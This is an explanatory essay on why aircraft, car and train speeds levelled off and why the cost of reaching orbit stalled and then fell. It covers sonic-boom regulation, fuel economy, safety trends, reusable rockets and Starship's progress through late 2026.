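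The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how people would react to sonic booms by having military aircraft produce 1,253 of them above Oklahoma City over six months in 1964 (BNN Bloomberg, *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde*, 2026). By the end, about a quarter of residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with eight booms a day. In earlier tests over St. Louis, 90% of residents interviewed said the booms interfered with their lives in some way, and 35% found them annoying. In 1967 the scientists William Shurcliff and John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, and many other countries also restricted it.

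### Fuel, fares and safety

Airliners stopped getting faster, but they improved in ways that mattered more to most passengers than speed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found that aircraft built in the late 1990s were about 70% more fuel-efficient per passenger-kilometre than those built forty years earlier, mostly because of better engines. MiGFlug reports that the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 burn 20% less fuel per seat than aircraft of the 1990s.

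These gains made Concorde less competitive over time. When it entered service, a typical high-bypass engine sent four or five times as much air around its core as through it. Engines on some recent airliners send more than twelve times as much. Concorde's engines had no bypass, and even a new supersonic engine can have only a modest bypass ratio, because a large fan creates too much drag at those speeds. A supersonic airliner therefore cannot fully match the gains that its subsonic competitors keep making from higher bypass ratios.

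The average price of flying a mile in the United States also fell by roughly half, adjusted for inflation, between 1980 and the late 2010s. Better aircraft were part of the reason, but Congress had also deregulated fares in 1978, and new airlines had increased competition.

Safety improved much more. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and his colleague Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell 39-fold in about fifty years, halving roughly every nine years. This decline was close to exponential, and it happened after airliner speeds had levelled off.

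### Did the overland ban matter most?

Boom Supersonic, an American company founded in 2014 to build a supersonic airliner, puts much of the blame on the 1973 ban. The company's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* argues that supersonic travel should have started with business jets, which are small and have customers who will pay for speed. But business jets fly 75% of their miles over land, where the ban removed the speed advantage. Established manufacturers studied the market and decided not to build a supersonic business jet. On this account, the ban blocked the usual way an expensive technology becomes cheaper. Smithsonian Magazine's *Search for Quiet SST* calls a supersonic airliner an "economic non-starter" while the American and European bans remain.

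The ban also made Concorde's engines a bigger problem. According to an article from *The Economist* quoted in Slashdot's *A New Engine Could Bring Back Supersonic Air-Travel*, the aircraft had to fly below Mach 1 over land, and its engines, designed for Mach 2, were very inefficient at those speeds. So an airline could not simply use Concorde as an ordinary jet for part of a journey.

Even so, fuel cost explains why airliners stopped getting faster better than the ban does. Congress stopped funding the 2707 two years before the ban. Pan Am and TWA, Concorde's most important American customers, gave up their purchase options in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect. They may have expected the ban, since the FAA had proposed it in 1970, but they also doubted the aircraft's economics. Oil prices then roughly quadrupled within a year. Supersonic flight remained legal over the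 Atlantic, where routes crossed very little land and there were many rich travellers. Concorde flew there for 27 years, and the British and French governments had already written off its development costs, but no manufacturer built a successor.

Boom Supersonic accepts much of this. It describes Concorde as having "unworkable airline economics", with 100 seats to fill at fares that eventually reached about $20,000 in 2016 dollars. It also says that modern technology would support a market for more than 1,000 supersonic airliners even if the overland ban remained. If so, the ban alone cannot have prevented such an aircraft, and airlines lacked a design they could afford to fly.

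The ban may still have mattered by preventing manufacturers from gaining experience. If each doubling of cumulative production cut the unit cost by 20%, building 320 aircraft instead of 20 would have reduced it by about 59%. But building more of the same aircraft does much less to reduce its fuel bill, which depends on the lift-to-drag ratio and the engines. A second generation could have improved both. Concorde's makers had planned a more efficient version, but it would still have used far more fuel than a 747.

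Boeing's Sonic Cruiser is useful evidence because the ban on supersonic flight did not apply to it. Boeing proposed the airliner in 2001, with a cruising speed of about Mach 0.95 to 0.98, too slow to produce a sonic boom but some 15% faster than its other long-distance jets. Airlines were more interested in lower operating costs, especially after air travel slumped that September, and Boeing dropped the aircraft in 2002. The company used some of the same technology in the 787, which flies at the usual speed and burns about 20% less fuel than the aircraft it replaced.

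Boom Supersonic also suspects that American officials wanted to protect their own industry from Concorde. It argues that if noise had been the real concern, "there would have been a noise limit, not a speed ...". The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) repeats the agency's explanation that in 1973 researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and that the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited to enforce one. The agency is defending its own decision, but the public reaction to the tests makes its explanation believable. Protectionism may have made the ban more appealing without being the main reason for it.

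Wave drag made fast airliners expensive, though not impossible, and most passengers would not pay enough to cover the extra cost. The law did the most damage to supersonic business jets, whose buyers care less about fuel costs. The wider claim that regulation caused technological stagnation needs evidence from other industries.

### Supersonic projects in late 2026

The FAA is now trying to replace the ban. Its proposed rule, which President Trump ordered in June 2025, would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States if the boom changes the pressure at ground level by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom changed it by about 2 pounds per square foot. According to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026), the proposal appeared on 2 July 2026 and the public had until 17 August to comment.

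An aircraft can meet this limit by using an effect called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so shock waves bend upwards as they descend. If the aircraft is flying slowly enough, they turn back before reaching the ground. In a standard atmosphere without wind, the speed of sound is about 340 metres per second at sea level and 295 at cruising height, which gives a limit of about

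340 / 295 ≈ Mach 1.15.

Boom Supersonic has demonstrated the technique with the XB-1, a small test aircraft that first flew faster than sound in January 2025. It has exceeded Mach 1 six times without an audible boom on the ground, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). The company's planned airliner, Overture, would cruise at Mach 1.7 over water and slow to between Mach 1.1 and 1.3 over land, depending on the weather. At Mach 1.15 it would be about 35% faster than an ordinary airliner at Mach 0.85. But wave drag is especially severe just above Mach 1, so Overture would burn much more fuel over land for a fairly small gain in speed.

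NASA's X-59 instead has a very long nose and unusual shape that keep the shock waves from merging, so that people on the ground should hear a quiet thump. It first flew in October 2025 and passed Mach 1 on 5 June 2026. A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions for which NASA designed it, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). On the first supersonic flight, loud booms from an accompanying F-15 hid any sound the X-59 made, as Hatfield (2026) explains in *NASA’s X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*. National Geographic's report that witnesses to the June test heard a "quiet thump" is therefore doubtful, at least for that flight. NASA plans to repeat the Oklahoma City test with this much quieter aircraft, flying it over several American communities and surveying residents.

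The proposed rule would not yet allow airliners to use this method. The FAA thinks low-boom designs need more research, so any boom above 0.11 pounds per square foot would remain illegal, however quiet it seemed to listeners. The International Civil Aviation Organization does not expect to finish its own standard for low-boom flight until 2031. The FAA also does not expect any manufacturer to apply for certification of a supersonic airliner without the necessary rule on take-off and landing noise. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* that the agency aims to complete both rules by mid-2027. The 1973 ban remains in force until the first of them takes effect.

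Overture is further away. On 21 November 2026 Boom Supersonic fired the core of its engine for the first time, running the compressor, combustor and high-pressure turbine together. Ryan (2026) notes in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* that the company must still develop the complete engine and have it certified. Boom's first product will be a 42-megawatt gas turbine for AI data centres, built around the same core, with deliveries planned from mid-2027. In an October press release, Boom Supersonic (2026) describes a factory that could make about 48 of these turbines a year, with a combined capacity of 2 gigawatts. Turbine sales could pay for the airliner's development, but they could also draw engineers and money away from it.

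Boom Supersonic is aiming for a first commercial flight in 2030, but one of its early customers expects delays. EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) reports that Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, said in October that Overture was "not going to happen in '29", but does not specify which milestone he meant. Boom estimates that Overture would fly from New York to London in about four hours, compared with about three and a half for Concorde.

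## Did cars and trains stop improving?

Cars kept improving long after traffic stopped getting faster, but American buyers took much of the improvement as power and size. The economist Christopher Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, estimated how much fuel economy they could have had instead. Knittel collected the specifications of nearly every car and light truck model sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006, about 27,000 entries in all, and fitted equations of this form:

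ln(miles per gallon) = T + a × ln(weight) + b × ln(horsepower) + c × ln(torque) + other features.

Torque is the engine's turning force, and the other features include fuel type and transmission. T has a separate value for each year. If a 2006 car goes farther on a gallon than a 1980 car of the same weight, power and torque, the difference appears in T, so the rise in T measures technical progress.

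By 2006, T had risen enough that fuel economy would have increased by nearly 60% if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. It actually rose by 15%. The table shows averages across the car models on sale, which rose slightly more.

| Average car on sale | 1980 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | 22.9 | 27.1 | +18% |
| Horsepower | 111 | 247 | +123% |
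| Weight (pounds) | 3,042 | 3,455 | +14% |
| Estimated time to reach 60 mph (seconds) | 13.1 | 8.1 | −39% |

In Knittel's estimates for cars, 10% less weight goes with 4.2% more fuel economy, and 10% less horsepower with 2.6% more. On those figures, the extra horsepower in the table made cars' fuel economy about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the extra weight made it about 5% lower. Buyers also switched to light trucks, such as pickups and SUVs, which rose from about 20% of sales in 1980 to 51% in 2004. Because of that switch, the average new vehicle gained less than 6.5% in fuel economy over those years, although cars and light trucks each gained more than 15%.

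Knittel had no direct data on how much manufacturers spent on engine technology, so some of the apparent progress may come from more expensive engines. Several indirect checks suggested that this source of error was small. Progress in cars averaged 3.5% a year in the early 1980s, while the government was tightening fuel economy standards, compared with 1.9% over the whole period. Petrol was also expensive in those years, and with only 26 annual changes to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of prices from that of the standards. Either way, someone extending the trend from 1985 would have overestimated later progress.

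### Road deaths and the land speed record

Driving also became much safer. The US Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives 45.3 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1909, 24.1 in 1921, 5.1 in 1960 and 1.1 in 2010. From 1921 to 2010 the rate halved about every 20 years. The risk of flying fell more than twice as fast after 1968. At the 1921 rate, the US would have had about 800,000 road deaths in 2025 instead of about 36,640.

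Better cars only partly explain the fall in the death rate, because governments also built safer roads and punished drunk driving, and hospitals got better at saving crash victims. The improvement has also stalled. The rate reached a low of 1.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2014 and rose to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, puts it at 1.10 in 2025, almost the same as fifteen years earlier. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The first half of the year is usually safer than the second, but if the second half improves on 2025 by as much as the first half did, the rate for 2026 will be about 1.07, just below the 2014 low.

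The land speed record has not changed since 1997, according to *Land speed record holder shatters hydrogen car record with 406-mph race* (Kovac, 2026). The first official record was 39 mph, set in an electric car in 1898. A rocket-powered car reached 622 mph in 1970, and Andy Green drove a jet-powered car at 763.035 mph in 1997. The new hydrogen record, set in August 2026, is 406.320 mph, slightly slower than a piston-engined car went in 1965. These records had little effect on ordinary drivers, whose speed depends on traffic and the law.

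### High-speed trains

Trains are a partial exception, because their service speeds rose after 1964, when Japan opened the first high-speed line, between Tokyo and Osaka. The table compares the fastest regular services of wheeled trains with their fastest test runs.

| Year | Fastest regular service (km/h) | Test record at the time (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 210, Japan | 331, France (1955) |
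| 1981 | 260, France | 380, France (1981) |
| 1990 | 300, France | 515, France (1990) |
| 2008 | 350, China | 575, France (2007) |
| 2025 | 350, China | 575, France (2007) |

Service speed rose by two-thirds in 61 years, or less than 1% a year. No railway carried passengers faster than the 1955 test run until 2008, when China did, and no train on wheels has come close in service to the 2007 record of 575 km/h. For that run, French engineers used a short train with larger wheels and raised the voltage in the overhead line. The test showed that wheels and rails could work at that speed, but not that a railway could afford to run that fast all day. China has been testing a train that it designed to carry passengers at 400 km/h.

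### Why speed levels off in everyday use

The track limits a train's speed. To keep the sideways force on passengers the same, the radius of a curve must increase with the square of the speed, so a line for 350 km/h needs curves with about 2.8 times the radius of those on a line for 210 km/h. Japan's N700 trains run at 300 km/h on the line west of Osaka but at 285 km/h on the original 1964 line, which has tighter curves. To run trains much faster there, the railway would have to build a new route.

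Time spent reaching stations and waiting also reduces the benefit of a faster train. If a passenger travels 400 km by rail and spends an hour getting to and from the stations, the whole journey takes 3 hours at 200 km/h, 2 hours 20 minutes at 300 km/h, and 2 hours at 400 km/h. The first increase in speed saves 40 minutes, while the second saves only 20 and raises air resistance by about 78%. In 1998, Ausubel and colleagues found that European intercity trains averaged only about 60 km/h, measured in a straight line between stops. Most passengers would have gained more from better connections and fewer stops than from a higher top speed.

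New vehicles spread faster when they can use an existing network. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) found that new technologies took market share from old ones along S-curves in the United States. Steamships had 1% of the merchant fleet's tonnage in 1819 but did not overtake sailing ships until the 1880s. Cars replaced horses within a few decades, probably in part because the roads were already there, though many were unpaved. FHWA lists 2.3 million miles of public road in 1900 and 4.2 million in 2024. Over the same period, the number of registered vehicles rose from 8,000 to 298 million. It doubled about every 20 months in the first decade of the century and in under five years after 1920. The next doubling, from 1925, took until 1948, partly because of the Depression and World War II.

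Ausubel and colleagues found S-curves in the networks too. Canals, railways, roads and airways each took over a growing share of the total length of American transport routes, and their periods of fastest growth came 50 to 60 years apart. They used this rhythm to predict that another fast mode would arrive in about 2000, and proposed maglevs, trains that float magnetically above a guideway. They described a line from Hamburg to Berlin as already under construction, but Germany cancelled it in 2000. Shanghai has run a short maglev line since the early 2000s, and a Japanese test train reached 603 km/h in 2015, but no country has yet opened a long-distance route. Four networks were too few to establish a regular rhythm, and the pattern did not indicate whether anyone would pay for a fifth.

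### An hour of travel a day

Ausubel and colleagues also argue that people spend about an hour a day travelling, whatever their income or means of transport. The idea comes from Yacov Zahavi, who studied household travel for the World Bank in the 1970s. The paper's evidence comes from surveys in about a dozen countries. The average was 70 minutes in Tokyo and in Switzerland, 60 minutes across 131 Japanese cities, and 52 minutes in a 1994 survey of 3,000 Americans. The two high results were 90 minutes in Lima and 109 in California. The Californian survey left out young children and may have counted time spent eating or banking in cars.

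The results therefore differ by a factor of two, partly because not all of the surveys included walking or weekends. But cars are about eight times as fast as walking, so travel time varies much less than speed. The paper's explanation, a basic instinct about the risk of leaving home, is speculative. Patricia Mokhtarian and Cynthia Chen, who reviewed the research in 2004, objected that travel time is constant only in averages over large populations, if at all. For individuals it varies with income, age, employment and where they live. If an average stays the same because changes in different groups cancel out, it may not stay the same in future.

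If the average does hold, faster transport lets people travel farther but does not give them more free time. In a one-hour round trip, someone walking at 5 km/h can reach an area of about 20 square kilometres. A car at 40 km/h makes that area about 64 times larger. When road tunnels cut the crossing of Hong Kong's harbour from about an hour to 5 or 10 minutes, daily crossings rose from 300,000 to 2 million, according to Ausubel and colleagues. The city's growth probably contributed, but the example suggests that speed is most valuable where it brings a new area within daily reach. Faster airliners change daily life much less. Ausubel and colleagues estimate that the average American spent 70 seconds a day in the air, so doubling the speed of every airliner would have saved about 35 seconds a day.

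The paper's long-range forecasts were inaccurate despite the constant hour. It predicted that the distance each person travels would keep growing by 2.7% a year, doubling in 25 years. Dividing FHWA's mileage by the population gives about 9,500 miles of driving per American in 1998, 10,100 in 2004 and 9,700 in 2024. Air travel grew, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. The forecast depended on a new, fast mode of transport replacing the car, which did not happen. The paper also underestimated growth in the number of vehicles. It predicted that the American total would rise from about 200 million to about 300 million during the twenty-first century, but the total had almost reached 300 million by 2024.

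### Battery cars and driverless taxis

Ausubel and colleagues expected hydrogen fuel cells to replace petrol engines, and doubted that the country could recycle 300 million large batteries made with lead or cadmium. Lithium batteries use neither metal, and the average price of a pack fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2025. In 2025, manufacturers sold more than 20 million electric cars worldwide (including plug-in hybrids), about a quarter of all new cars, and fewer than 20,000 fuel-cell cars.

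An electric car uses roughly a third as much energy per mile as a similar petrol car, measured at the vehicle. It also weakens the trade-off that Knittel found, because a powerful electric motor wastes little extra energy in ordinary driving. In September 2025 a Chinese electric car reached 308 mph, faster than any petrol production car, but on public roads electric cars travel at the same speeds as the cars they replace.

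Nakicenovic describes a rule from earlier research that a new technology will replace the old one once it has taken a few percent of the market. Electric cars have passed that point worldwide, but the rule is not reliable. In Knittel's data, diesels fell from 4.2% of new American cars in 1980 to 0.3% in 2004, largely because of stricter limits on soot. Electric cars are also vulnerable to policy changes. Their share of new American cars fell from about 10% to 6% in the last quarter of 2025, after Congress ended a federal tax credit.

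Driverless taxis are at a much earlier stage. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported in February 2026 that it had provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple its 2024 total, and was now providing about 400,000 a week. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 a week in October 2025. If Americans make three or four trips a day, as Ausubel and colleagues estimate, Waymo provides about one in 20,000 of those trips, a share far too small to show where an S-curve might level off.

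Waymo also reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. These are the company's own figures, but the difference is large. We can't yet compare deaths in the same way, because at the national rate human drivers would cause only about 1.4 deaths over that distance.

Battery cars mostly continue the old trend, in which a new kind of vehicle uses existing roads and is cheaper and more energy-efficient but no faster. Driverless taxis are more likely to begin a new trend. Their progress depends more on software and computing than on engines, and they could resume the fall in road deaths that stalled after 2010. Because passengers could work or sleep on the way, they may also accept much longer journeys, so the hour people spend travelling each day could grow even if traffic moves no faster.

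## Why did the cost of reaching orbit stall and then fall?

Launch costs fell quickly in the 1960s, barely changed for about twenty years, and have been falling again since the 1990s. Airliner and car speeds also stalled, but they never started rising again. Rocket engines have improved only slightly since the 1970s, so most of the explanation lies in how governments and companies built rockets, who paid for them, and whether the rockets were reused.

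### The rocket equation

A rocket accelerates by throwing exhaust backwards. If a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass of propellant dm at speed vₑ, conservation of momentum means that its own speed rises by vₑ × dm/m. Adding up these small steps as the tanks empty gives the rocket equation,

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁),

where Δv is the total gain in speed, m₀ is the mass at lift-off and m₁ is the mass left when the propellant has gone.

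A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s. On the way there, a rocket loses roughly another 1.6 km/s to gravity and air resistance, so it needs about 9.4 km/s in all. Engines that burn kerosene or methane with oxygen have an exhaust speed of about 3.5 km/s, which gives

m₀/m₁ = e^(9.4/3.5) ≈ 15.

About 93% of the lift-off mass is therefore propellant, and the remaining 7% has to include the tanks, engines and payload. Hydrogen raises the exhaust speed to about 4.4 km/s and lowers the ratio to 8.5, but it needs much bigger tanks. The Space Shuttle's engines already reached that speed in 1981, and no practical chemical fuel does much better.

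If tanks and engines make up 6% of a fuelled rocket's weight, a single-stage rocket can carry only 0.9% of its lift-off weight to orbit as payload. At 7%, it can carry no payload at all. Rockets get around this by dropping empty stages on the way up. Two stages that each supply half of the speed raise the payload to about 4.6%, a little less than Concorde's 6%.

Such small margins make reuse difficult, because a stage that lands needs spare propellant, legs or a heat shield. In the two-stage example, each kilogram of landing equipment on the upper stage reduces the payload by a kilogram, while each kilogram on the first stage reduces it by only about 0.2 kg. According to Shubov (2021), in *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System*, the American company SpaceX suspended its plans to recover the upper stage of its Falcon 9 rocket in 2014 because the equipment would have been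 too heavy, but continued with the first stage.

Propellant is a tiny part of the cost of a launch. Shubov puts the price of liquid methane and oxygen at about $184 per tonne. The two-stage rocket burns about 20 kg of propellant for each kilogram of payload, which costs less than $4 at that price. The average cost of launching a kilogram in 2025 was about a thousand times higher.

Most of the money spent on a launch pays for the vehicle and the people who build and launch it. Until the 2010s, operators threw away nearly every rocket after one flight. An airline that did the same with a $200 million aircraft carrying 300 passengers would have to add about $670,000 to each ticket. Reusing rockets could therefore greatly reduce launch costs without better engines or fuel.

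### Two histories of launch cost

In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) compiled 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025, covering more than 330 rocket versions from all the major spacefaring countries. They divided the cost of producing each rocket, in 2024 dollars, by the most it could carry to low orbit. The average fell from $87,023 per kilogram in 1960 to about $20,000 in the early 1970s. It then rose slightly and stayed broadly level until the early 1990s. By 2025 it had fallen to $3,868.

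The average excludes development costs and assumes that every rocket flew full. When Terzi and Nicoli could not find the cost of one version of a rocket, they sometimes used the cost of the most closely related one.

A forecaster in 1972 would have had twelve years of data showing costs falling by about 11.5% a year. Extending that trend to 1990 gives about $2,200 per kilogram, which the average cost has still not reached.

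Harry Jones's 2018 NASA conference paper, *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, compares individual rockets by date of first flight. The table gives some of its results in 2018 dollars.

| Rocket | First flight | Cost per kg to low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard (US) | 1957 | $894,700 |
| Delta E (US) | 1960 | $167,800 |
| Proton (Soviet Union) | 1965 | $4,100 |
| Saturn V (US) | 1967 | $5,200 |
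| Space Shuttle (US) | 1981 | $61,700 |
| Ariane 5G (Europe) | 1996 | $13,100 |
| Falcon 9 (US) | 2010 | $2,700 |
| Falcon Heavy (US) | 2018 | $1,400 |

Rockets introduced between 1970 and 2000 averaged $18,500 per kilogram to orbit, with no clear trend, and the big drop came with Falcon 9 in 2010. Terzi and Nicoli's average starts falling almost twenty years earlier and falls more gradually, mainly because it covers every rocket in use. A cheap new rocket lowers the average only as it gains a larger share of launches, and a shift towards cheaper old rockets also lowers the average.

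Harry Jones's method also makes the drop look more sudden than it was. His $2,700 figure divides Falcon 9's advertised price in 2018 by its maximum payload at the time, but the version that flew in 2010 could lift only about 10 tonnes, at roughly $5,000 per kilogram. The older figures are also uncertain. In 2026, Jones, Arredondo and colleagues at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government, published a cost of $10,714 per kilogram for the Saturn V, about twice Harry Jones's estimate.

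### Why costs stopped falling

NASA's share of American federal spending fell from about 4.4% in 1966, at the height of the Apollo programme, to about 1% by 1975. NASA launched a Saturn V, the largest American rocket, for the last time in 1973, although two more were available. The rocket was cheap per kilogram only when it carried close to 140 tonnes, and after Apollo nobody had regular loads of that size. So the average cost of reaching orbit rose slightly when the Saturn V went out of use, even though engineers still knew how to build it.

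The remaining buyers were mostly governments, which cared more about reliability than price. Suppose a military satellite costs $1 billion and a launch costs $100 million. A rival rocket that is 20% cheaper but fails on three more flights in every hundred saves $20 million per launch and adds $30 million to the expected loss. Choosing the more reliable rocket is sensible, but it gives manufacturers little reason to try cheaper designs. Expensive launches also made satellites more expensive, because designers spent heavily to save weight, and the higher price of satellites made buyers even more cautious.

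Many rockets descended from ballistic missiles, which engineers had designed for performance rather than low cost. Governments also preferred their own country's rockets, whatever the price. Terzi and Nicoli found that before 1995 costs rose within each family of rockets, and that the average fell only because payload moved to cheaper families.

Lack of practice cannot explain the stall. According to Shubov, the 1970s had 1,231 launches, more than any other decade up to 2015. If costs had followed an experience curve, they would have kept falling as launches accumulated, but for about twenty years they did not.

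### The Space Shuttle

NASA designed the Space Shuttle to make launches cheap by reusing most of the vehicle. Its side boosters and winged orbiter returned to Earth, and only the external fuel tank was new for each flight. The table compares expectations from the early 1970s with the results.

| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per year | Up to about 60 | 4 or 5 on average, 9 at most |
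| Cost per flight (2010 dollars) | About $77 million | About $1.55 billion |
| Cost per kg to low orbit (2015–2018 dollars) | About $2,200, later $400–600 | About $61,700 |

The costs per flight come from Shubov, who gives a total of $209 billion for 135 flights and describes this as 20 times the original plan. The expected costs per kilogram, also from Shubov, were experts' forecasts for space launch in general. The actual costs include development. NASA's 2011 estimate, which excluded development, was about $750 million per flight. Harry Jones considers that estimate far too low, but even it implies a cost of about $27,000 per kilogram.

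The Shuttle orbiter's weight was part of the problem. It weighed about 78 tonnes and carried at most 27.5 tonnes of payload, so even with a full load, about three-quarters of the mass that reached orbit was the orbiter itself, which then returned to Earth.

The larger problem was that most costs were fixed. Launch operations alone employed about 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants, and NASA had to pay them however often the Shuttle flew. NASA's 2011 estimate assumed $3 billion a year for four flights. If that had covered 50 flights, each would have cost $60 million, less than originally planned. But the Shuttle needed so much inspection and repair between missions that it could not fly nearly that often. Reuse saves money only if preparing a used vehicle costs much less than building a new one and the fixed costs are spread over enough flights.

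The Shuttle also held back its U.S. competitors, because NASA originally planned to use it for all American launches. That policy ended after the orbiter Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. In 1988 President Reagan ordered the government to encourage private launch companies instead (Su, Yang and Sweeting, *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, 2026). Boeing and Lockheed Martin developed new rockets and began competing for government launches with them in 2002, but in 2006 they combined their launch businesses, leaving the government with a single supplier.

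### Private competition and reuse

Falcon 9 was much cheaper than its American rivals before SpaceX had reused any part of it. The rocket first flew in 2010, and no booster landed until December 2015. Jones attributes the low cost mainly to simple design and in-house production. SpaceX made most components itself, largely at one site, and fitted the first stage with nine identical engines. Its established competitor relied on hundreds of subcontractors across the country.

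NASA tested part of this explanation by putting Falcon 9 into its cost model. The model predicted that development under a traditional contract, which reimburses a company's costs and adds a fee, would have cost $1,383 million. NASA estimated that SpaceX actually spent $443 million, 68% less. Public money was still important, and in 2008 NASA agreed to pay SpaceX $1.6 billion for 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station. Unlike a company on a traditional contract, SpaceX worked for a fixed price and kept whatever it saved.

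NASA's cost of delivering cargo to the space station fell by a factor of about four, from about $106,000 per kilogram on the Shuttle to about $25,000 on Falcon 9. The cost of a simple launch to low orbit fell by a factor of more than twenty. The saving on station deliveries was smaller because Falcon 9 needs a separate capsule to carry cargo there.

Competition also affected the older companies. Su and colleagues built a model of the American launch market in which rockets become cheaper and more reliable with use. In the model, SpaceX's entry doubled the probability that its established rival would choose to develop a low-cost rocket. But without innovation, a central planner does better than the market unless central control raises production costs by at least 38%. Su and colleagues could not observe launch costs directly and took the rate of learning from industry sources, so their results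 depend on the accuracy of those assumptions.

Reuse came later and saved little at first, though SpaceX's president said in 2017 that refurbishing its first reflown orbital booster had cost "substantially less than half" as much as building a new one. By June 2026 a single booster had returned from its 35th flight, according to Jones, Arredondo and colleagues. Falcon 9 flew more than 165 times in 2025, mostly to launch satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet service. Starlink had enough payload to keep reusable rockets in regular use, which no customer ever did for the Shuttle.

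SpaceX has passed little of the saving on to customers. In 2020 Elon Musk, its chief executive, put the cost of one more launch with a used booster at about $15 million, but the advertised price was about four times that. Falcon 9's posted prices have risen since 2011, according to the trade website New Space Economy. Jones, Arredondo and colleagues put the price at about $4,000 per kilogram, based on the smaller payload Falcon 9 can carry when its booster saves propellant for landing.

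Despite these prices, SpaceX's launch business lost money in 2025 on revenue of about $4.1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026). The loss is probably weak evidence about Falcon 9's profitability, because the company spent $3 billion that year developing the rocket's successor, Starship.

### Can a kilogram cost $273 by 2040?

Terzi and Nicoli also used their data to forecast costs of $1,569 per kilogram in 2030 and $273 in 2040, according to the University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*. They assumed that yearly payload would grow by 13.3% annually, its average rate since 2010, from 4,900 tonnes in 2025 to 32,000 tonnes in 2040.

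The result depends on the learning rate. Terzi and Nicoli found that each doubling of cumulative payload cut costs by 21.2% over the whole period, but by 17% during the Cold War and 44% afterwards. If cumulative payload grows by 13.3% a year, it will double about 2.7 times by 2040. The table shows the result at each learning rate.

| Learning rate | Doublings needed to reach $273 | Cost per kg in 2040 after 2.7 doublings |
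|---|---|---|
| 17% (Cold War) | 14.2 | $2,340 |
| 21.2% (1960–2025) | 11.1 | $2,030 |
| 44% (since the Cold War) | 4.6 | $810 |
| About 62% (implied by the forecast) | 2.7 | $273 |

The headline rate of 21.2% is therefore far too low. Eleven doublings would multiply everything humanity has ever launched by about 2,000. Even the 44% rate gives a cost three times higher than the forecast. Terzi and Nicoli used a steeper rate, estimated only from the years since 2010, when a statistical test showed a break in the trend. Their published forecasts imply a rate of just over 60%.

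At the 44% rate, the cumulative payload would have to grow by about 24% a year to bring the cost down to $273. The yearly payload has grown by 31% a year since 2020, so that growth is possible for a while, but sustaining it would mean launching more than 100,000 tonnes a year by 2040.

The rate at which costs have fallen since 2010 is a weak basis for a 15-year forecast because it mostly reflects the arrival of one rocket, Falcon 9. Within a given family of rockets, costs fell by only about 6% per doubling, or 8% after the Cold War. Over the past three decades, moving payload to cheaper rockets has lowered costs more than these reductions within families, and most of that move has already happened. SpaceX now launches about 75% of the world's payload. If it does so at $2,700 per kilogram, all other rockets must average about $7,400 for the overall average to be $3,868. Moving the rest of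 the payload to Falcon 9 would lower that average by only another 30%.

Terzi and Nicoli tested their method by using only data up to 2015 to predict later launch costs. Costs fell faster than predicted, and they conclude that their forecasts are probably too cautious. However, Falcon 9 was already flying in 2015, so the test covers the spread of an existing rocket. Reaching the costs forecast for 2040 would require a rocket far cheaper than Falcon 9.

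They also recognise that governments may pay more to avoid depending on SpaceX. According to the journalist Leonard David's summary of a companion study, American launch costs are less than a third of European ones, and only the United States and Europe show an experience curve. Expensive national rockets would raise the average cost considerably. If 90% of payload flew at $200 per kilogram and the rest at $3,000, the average would be $480.

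### Starship in late 2026

Starship is SpaceX's attempt to build a fully reusable rocket. Its booster and upper stage return to the launch site, where mechanical arms on the tower catch them. SpaceX designed it to carry about 150 tonnes to low orbit.

Starship's first 13 test flights were all suborbital. The 14th reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released 26 Starlink satellites, despite losing an engine on the way up, according to Foust's *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (2026) and Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The 15th flight began on 13 November and released another 26. The next day, after 14 orbits, the tower caught the upper stage, the first catch of an upper stage returning from orbit, according to Greenwood's *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (2026). The booster's engines had stopped too early during its return, and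 the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

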